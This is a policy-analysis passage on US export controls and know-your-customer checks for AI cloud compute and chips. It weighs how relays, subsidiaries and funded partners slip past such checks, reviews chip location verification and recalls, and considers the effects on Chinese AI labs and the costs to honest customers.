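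Secret evidence explains much less about the cases where a status changed suddenly. The Biden and Trump administrations had access to the same intelligence on Cuba. Iraq's 1982 removal from the list looked worse once the secret record became public. The committee that approved DeepSeek's listing could see classified evidence, so any secret that justified the delay would have to be one the committee did not have. WuXi's case is also a reason not to trust a file just because it is secret.

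### What would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be a record of what officials recommended before anyone weighed the politics. Peed proposes independent fact finders for the state-sponsor list, modelled on the US Commission on International Religious Freedom. That commission recommends countries for a separate State Department list. In its first years it repeatedly recommended Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Turkmenistan, but by 2003 the Secretary of State had named only Burma, China, Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Sudan. The gap between the commission's recommendations and the final list is a rough measure of how much diplomacy affects listings, though politicians choose the commissioners, so their recommendations are not a neutral record of conduct.

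BIS already has the equivalent in its committee's votes. If it published them after a few years, outsiders could count how many companies approved for listing were never listed, and check whether that number rose during trade talks. The DeepSeek report is in effect a leak of one such comparison.

Researchers could also collect every company that prosecutors, journalists or agencies have accused of diverting chips, whether or not BIS listed it, and test whether nationality or the state of trade talks predicts a listing, holding the seriousness of the accusation constant. Conduct clearly matters to some extent, since the 32 companies that BIS listed in September 2025 included three in Turkey, a NATO ally, two in the United Arab Emirates and one each in Taiwan, India and Singapore. Mondaq's *BIS Announces Addition Of 32 Entities To The Entity List* (2025) gives the reasons, which include diverting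 goods to Russia and Iran and evading inspections. These companies were mostly obscure, however, and offending their governments did the United States little harm. A fair test would also need to include large companies from friendly countries.

The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule and the Chinese suspension of its own listings both expire on 10 January 2027, which may provide a natural test. If the truce collapses and BIS lists DeepSeek within weeks based on the 2025 evidence, political relations will have determined the timing. If BIS lists DeepSeek while the truce holds and cites something new, such as the distillation campaigns, that would be good evidence that listings follow conduct. If the truce is extended again and DeepSeek remains unlisted, the political explanation would fit best, unless BIS removed the company from consideration and explained why.

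## What can customer checks achieve, and at what cost?

If BIS lists DeepSeek in January, that will stop a sale only if the seller knows DeepSeek is behind the order. Sellers try to find this out through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks developed to keep out money launderers.

### Five steps borrowed from banks

A bank identifies the customer and the people who own or control it. It then judges whether the stated purpose of the account makes sense, watches how the customer uses it, and reports suspicious activity to the government. Suppose a new trading company in Dubai opens an account to pay for machine parts. If $5 million arrives from an unrelated shipping company in the second week, the bank should ask why, and report the payment if the answer is unconvincing.

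*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies that rent out computing power make similar checks, and draws lessons from the banks' experience. One lesson is that checks need enforcement. American regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their deposits into smaller amounts. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

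Shell companies have been harder to deal with. From January 2024 the US Treasury required companies registered in the United States to name the people who control them, but it dropped the requirement for American companies in March 2025.

### Which step fails

The checks fail at different points for a relay service, a foreign subsidiary and a partner that takes a barred state's money.

| Step | Relay service | Foreign subsidiary | Funded partner |
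|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Finds the account holder instead of the user | Works | Finds only the partner |
| Find the owner | Investigates the wrong party | Works if company records are accurate | Fails if the funder owns little or nothing |
| Judge the purpose | The relay can invent one | Plausible, but head office may have another | Usually genuine |
| Watch behaviour | Best chance of detection | Can reveal distillation, but not who uses the answers | Reveals little about who receives the results |
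| Report | Names an account that the relay will replace | Names a real company | Often nothing obvious to report |

A relay defeats an identity check even if the account holder's documents are genuine, because someone else writes the requests. The provider then has to rely on account behaviour, as Anthropic did when it linked thousands of Alibaba accounts by an instruction they shared.

A subsidiary does not need to evade customer checks. Tencent's Singapore unit can give its real name, and a provider can easily find out that Tencent owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic could run the same checks on the unit and still reach opposite decisions, because they disagree about whether a Chinese-owned company should have access.

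Funded partners are the hardest customers to screen. Egan and Heim would have providers look for anyone who owns at least 25% of a customer or has substantial control over it, so a state fund that owns 15% of a laboratory would usually pass. They also suggest treating an unclear source of funding as a warning sign and requiring the customer to explain it or lose access. This could expose a start-up that cannot explain where $20 million came from, but an institute could truthfully name a public research grant and keep its access.

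### From a cloud proposal to the November rule

Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought rented computing power was easier to control than exported chips. A cloud company can see how much each customer uses and cut off their access at any time, while the government cannot call back a chip already in China. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would take business from American cloud companies and push Chinese developers towards other suppliers.

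Egan and Heim wanted the checks to apply only to customers using about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Providers could work this out from billing records without looking at a customer's data. Only a handful of customers would have qualified in 2023, so Egan and Heim expected the cost to be low. Providers would verify each customer's registration, directors and owners. They would also report high-risk customers and refuse this much computing power to companies on the Entity List unless they had a licence.

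A customer could avoid such a threshold by splitting one large training project among several cloud companies, a tactic called structuring. The companies could spot this by comparing records, but Egan and Heim warn that American competition law may limit what rivals can share.

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for cloud customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving on before investigators could trace them. President Biden added AI training to the plan in October 2023. The combined proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and to make foreign resellers verify theirs. The American companies would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained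 a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

Mayer Brown (2024) compared the identity checks to those that banks had run for many years. The proposal was broad, however, and also covered proxy services and the networks that deliver web pages (Slack, Duffy and colleagues, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*).

Companies and other commenters raised objections when BIS first consulted on the idea in 2021. Most expected a substantial burden, since cloud companies normally asked for little more than an email address and a means of payment. Some thought capable hackers would get past any identity check, and others thought foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. BIS responded by offering exemptions to companies with good security practices.

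*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still described the rule as unfinished in March 2025. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, which was half of the rule's legal basis, and BIS does not appear to have completed the rule since.

BIS turned instead to the chip trade, and in May 2025 it warned foreign data centres that training models for Chinese companies could require a licence, as Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) explains. It also told exporters to look more closely at data centres larger than 10 megawatts. In January 2026 it made some chip sales to China conditional on the buyer using "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register. A Chinese buyer is therefore supposed to keep the Chinese military's suppliers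 off its servers, but American officials would find it very difficult to verify that it does.

Under the November 2026 rule on data centres, a chip seller must also know its customer's customers, a duty that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes as "two layers deep". For example, a Taiwanese company that sells servers to a data centre in Norway must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them indirectly. BIS included indirect control to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

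In practice, the checks may have to go deeper. WilmerHale notes that data centres also have to ask whom their customers train models for. Suppliers must warn buyers that a later change of use could require a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Katten advises data centres to forbid resale in their contracts, reserve the right to audit and suspend customers, and add up the computing power they supply to each corporate group. It wants lenders to check too, since a data centre may be unable to repay its loans if it loses its main customer because a licence is refused.

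Customer checks depend on honest answers. A data centre that earns most of its income from one customer has little incentive to question that customer's answers. More paperwork might not have changed Nvidia's quick approval of Megaspeed. But paperwork makes it harder for a seller to claim ignorance afterwards, so requiring checks may do more to deter careless sellers than to catch determined buyers.

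Customers could also get around the rule by splitting their rentals across data centres. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres would have 7,000 in total, but each data centre would apparently stay below the limit of about 758, provided the sites did not work as a pool. A seller checking one data centre would not see the rentals at the other nine. The company could not easily train one large model this way, but it could run existing models or train several small ones.

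### Other ways to detect a barred user

Monitoring use, the main alternative for API access, can expose a relay or a distillation campaign regardless of the documents the customer supplied. OpenAI said it disrupted an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of its models and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA (2026). Monitoring reduces customers' privacy because the provider has to analyse what they ask. It also works poorly on a customer who sends a few ordinary requests, and the Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1.

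Providers can also divide access by capability, with light checks for ordinary use and strict ones for the most dangerous abilities, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Tiers limit what a disguised customer can get, though they do not detect one. They do little to prevent distillation of general programming skill, which a provider has to sell to everybody, and strict filters hinder some legitimate security work.

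For chips, Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods, based on judgment rather than test results, by how hard they are to evade and how much access they require. They rate enhanced KYC checks as medium because a skilled buyer can hide behind a complicated corporate structure. Comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business gets a low rating because a front company can choose a line of business that justifies a large order.

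They rate remote location checks as high. These checks time a signal to a chip and back to limit how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be no more than about 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. Each chip signs its answer with a built-in cryptographic key, which stops another chip from replying in its place.

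An owner can slow a chip's reply to hide where the chip is. The owner can also use an unusually fast private line to make a chip look closer than it is, if the test allows for the delays of ordinary internet traffic. Taking over the server that measures the time would defeat the method altogether. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing its own version, starting with Blackwell chips. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks for exported chips.

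Avellar and Grunewald also rate random recalls as high. BIS would choose serial numbers and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to the nearest American embassy or trade office. The sample can be small. Megaspeed had about 50,000 uncounted processors out of 136,000. If all of them had left the country, a request for ten chips chosen at random would have had a 99% chance of including at least one. The disruption would be small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia processors, operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

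Neither method helps against rental, because a rented chip is where it should be. Auditors could instead check how much computing power each customer received by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the share of it in use, the number of seconds and the number of chips. A customer that ran 1,000 H100s at half their peak speed for 30 days would have performed about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a little over 1% of BIS's old 10<sup>26</sup> threshold for model weights.

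Tracking how much computing power a customer uses measures the amount of work but not its purpose. Egan and Heim suggest that the type of cluster and the connections between its chips can help distinguish training a model from running one, without anyone reading the customer's data. Some cloud companies deliberately make that data unreadable even to themselves. Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may need little computing power.

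| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Listed companies and declared owners | Relays and funded partners | Paperwork, and refusals of honest customers |
| Monitoring of use | Relays, distillation, attacks | Small or ordinary-looking use | Privacy |
| Access tiers | Nobody, but they limit the harm | Distillation of ordinary skills | Obstacles for legitimate security work |
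| Location checks and recalls | Smuggled chips | Rented chips | Servers, storage and staff abroad |
| Audits of computing power | Large rentals | Purpose, and use split among providers | Access to customers' billing records |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips with a tamper-proof cap on the number of operations they can perform, alongside customer checks and a global registry of chips, to let governments pause dangerous AI training everywhere. The paper acknowledges that the hardware is not ready.

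### The effect on Chinese laboratories

On 26 November 2026 Reuters reported that American measures had begun to slow two Chinese developers (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times, 2026). According to the report, Z.AI (Zhipu) had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation at American companies, and thought the new chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or later.

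The chip rule can hardly explain the missed date, because it took effect only on 19 November and data centres have until February to license existing rentals. If American measures had an effect by the missed date, it came mostly from the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic put on their own models.

The case for the safeguards is plausible but weakly supported. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.AI's previous releases, and developers often miss deadlines on projects of that size for technical reasons. A company insider may also prefer to blame Washington for a delay. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Three days before the report, it had released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters with only 750 billion.

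Moonshot looks more exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and has preferred suppliers abroad. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person familiar with its operations said the interval between major releases could grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, and that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Boursorama's *Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques* (2026), a French version of the Reuters report, adds that capacity in China would not make up for the loss.

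This forecast is a worst case, because the rule still lets Moonshot rent below the limit, use data centres that obtain licences, or rent chips in the United States. American providers may not want the business, however.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5 | Reported event | Two people familiar with the matter |
| Safeguards caused part of the delay | Explanation | One of them |
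| GLM-5.5 will slip to 2027 | Forecast | The same person |
| Moonshot now takes training data from Google and Meta models | Reported event | One person |
| Moonshot's major releases will be a year or more apart | Forecast, if it loses all overseas computing power | One person |
| The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% in November | Measurement | A price index |

The B300 figure is the only measurement in the table. The hourly price fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 later in November, as Asian data centres began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. A fall in Chinese demand could explain the drop, but prices for computing power change for many reasons, and this change covers only a few weeks.

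Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA he expects safeguards against distillation to matter most for post-training, which refines an existing model, and so for the smaller updates between flagship models. He expects limits on rented chips to matter most for pretraining, which builds a new model's basic abilities and takes far more computing power. If he is right, most of the chip rule's effect will show up in 2027.

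Both companies have substitutes and have started to use them. The person who described Moonshot's difficulties with data from OpenAI and Anthropic said it had turned to the latest models from Google and Meta instead. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3, and Google and Meta did not immediately respond to requests for comment. If the account is accurate, safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic moved some of the traffic to their competitors, so the effect of such safeguards depends on the least careful provider with a good model.

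Moonshot has also looked for computing power in Europe. cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*, a German-language Reuters report, says the company had relied mainly on servers in Southeast Asia. Using European servers would avoid the licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours, but not the limit on renting chips to Chinese companies. Moonshot reportedly also cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and declined to comment on it.

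Chinese chips would be the most important substitute in the long run. In 2025, at the urging of Chinese authorities, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training failed even though Huawei sent engineers to help, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that experts still expected Chinese chipmakers to catch up.

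DeepSeek and Zhipu have continued to work with Huawei. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, while Chinese developers become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. A policy that works in 2027 could therefore be less effective by 2030.

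Publishing weights also helps with a shortage of chips for serving users. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that chip restrictions had hurt Chinese companies more in serving users than in training. Moonshot admitted that its Kimi K2 service was very slow. Because the weights were public, companies abroad with plenty of Nvidia chips could run the model for customers whom Moonshot could not serve.

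Critics had already declared the restrictions a failure by then. Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy* (2025), an opinion article, noted that Z.ai released a competitive model about six months after the US added it to the Entity List, and that the model ran on only eight H20 chips. But the number of chips needed to run a model is weak evidence of the number needed to train it, and the listing did not stop Z.ai from renting computing power abroad at the time. The release shows that the listing did not prevent Z.ai from building a competitive model, but not how much further the company would have got without it.

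### The cost to everyone else

Checks also refuse honest customers, who can outnumber the fronts refused when fronts are rare. Imagine a provider with a million customers, of whom 1,000 are fronts. A check that refused 90% of the fronts and 1% of the other customers would turn away 900 fronts and 9,990 honest customers, so about 92% of those refused would be honest. At a data centre with 200 large customers, ten of them fronts, the same check would refuse nine fronts and about two honest customers. This is a good reason to concentrate checks on large rentals, as Egan and Heim proposed, and to be wary of strict identity checks on everyone who wants a $20 chatbot subscription.

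The checks would flag customers with ties to a country of concern more often than others. Egan and Heim's possible warning signs include directors with posts at research institutions in such a country, and internet addresses there. A Canadian start-up whose chief scientist also teaches in Beijing would show one of these signs. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would report such a customer to the government rather than refuse it, but refusing may be cheaper than writing the report.

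Strict identity checks would also encourage a trade in other people's documents. Banks already deal with criminals who use stolen identities or pay people to open accounts in their own names. The merchants who supply relays would have an incentive to do the same, and the person named on the account could face a ban or an investigation over someone else's requests. The checks would still raise the merchants' costs, which could make relay access more expensive and reduce demand for it.

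Honest users would have to hand over their documents as well. A provider that stores millions of passport scans becomes a target for thieves, and a dissident using a false name would have to trust the company not to reveal the real one. Some commenters on the American cloud proposal asked how it would fit with European and Californian privacy law. BIS replied that those laws either did not protect the information or exempted it.

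The financial cost is easier to estimate for banks than for AI companies. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. AI checks would cost far less if they covered only a few very large customers. But the November limit is much lower than the GPT-4 scale Egan and Heim had in mind, so more data centres will have to pay for checks.

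Better checks could let some users keep access they would otherwise lose. With reliable records of nationality, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 open to Americans in June. Those records would not have helped a British hospital, which would still be foreign even if it passed every check. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models, and that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Most allies therefore cannot build their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that these countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on hardware they control, and keep models with published weights in reserve.

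When the penalty for one bad customer is very large, companies may drop many others too, as banks have done. HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion in 2012 over failures in its money-laundering and sanctions controls. The next year Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, the largest serving Somalia, where families depended on money from relatives abroad and had few banks. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction. Barclays did not need proof that Dahabshiil's customers were financing terrorism, because the profit from the account was small and the possible fine was large. The US Treasury has since warned that dropping whole groups of customers pushes payments into channels that regulators cannot see. A programmer whom every AI provider refuses may similarly turn to a relay.

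Chip sellers may already be doing something similar. Nvidia has asked its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report cited by Boursorama. The November rule requires a licence for many of those sales but does not ban them. Nvidia did not immediately comment, and the halt may last only while its lawyers study the rule. Until it ends, a Thai university with no Chinese connections would have trouble buying a server, even if it answered the seller's questions thoroughly.
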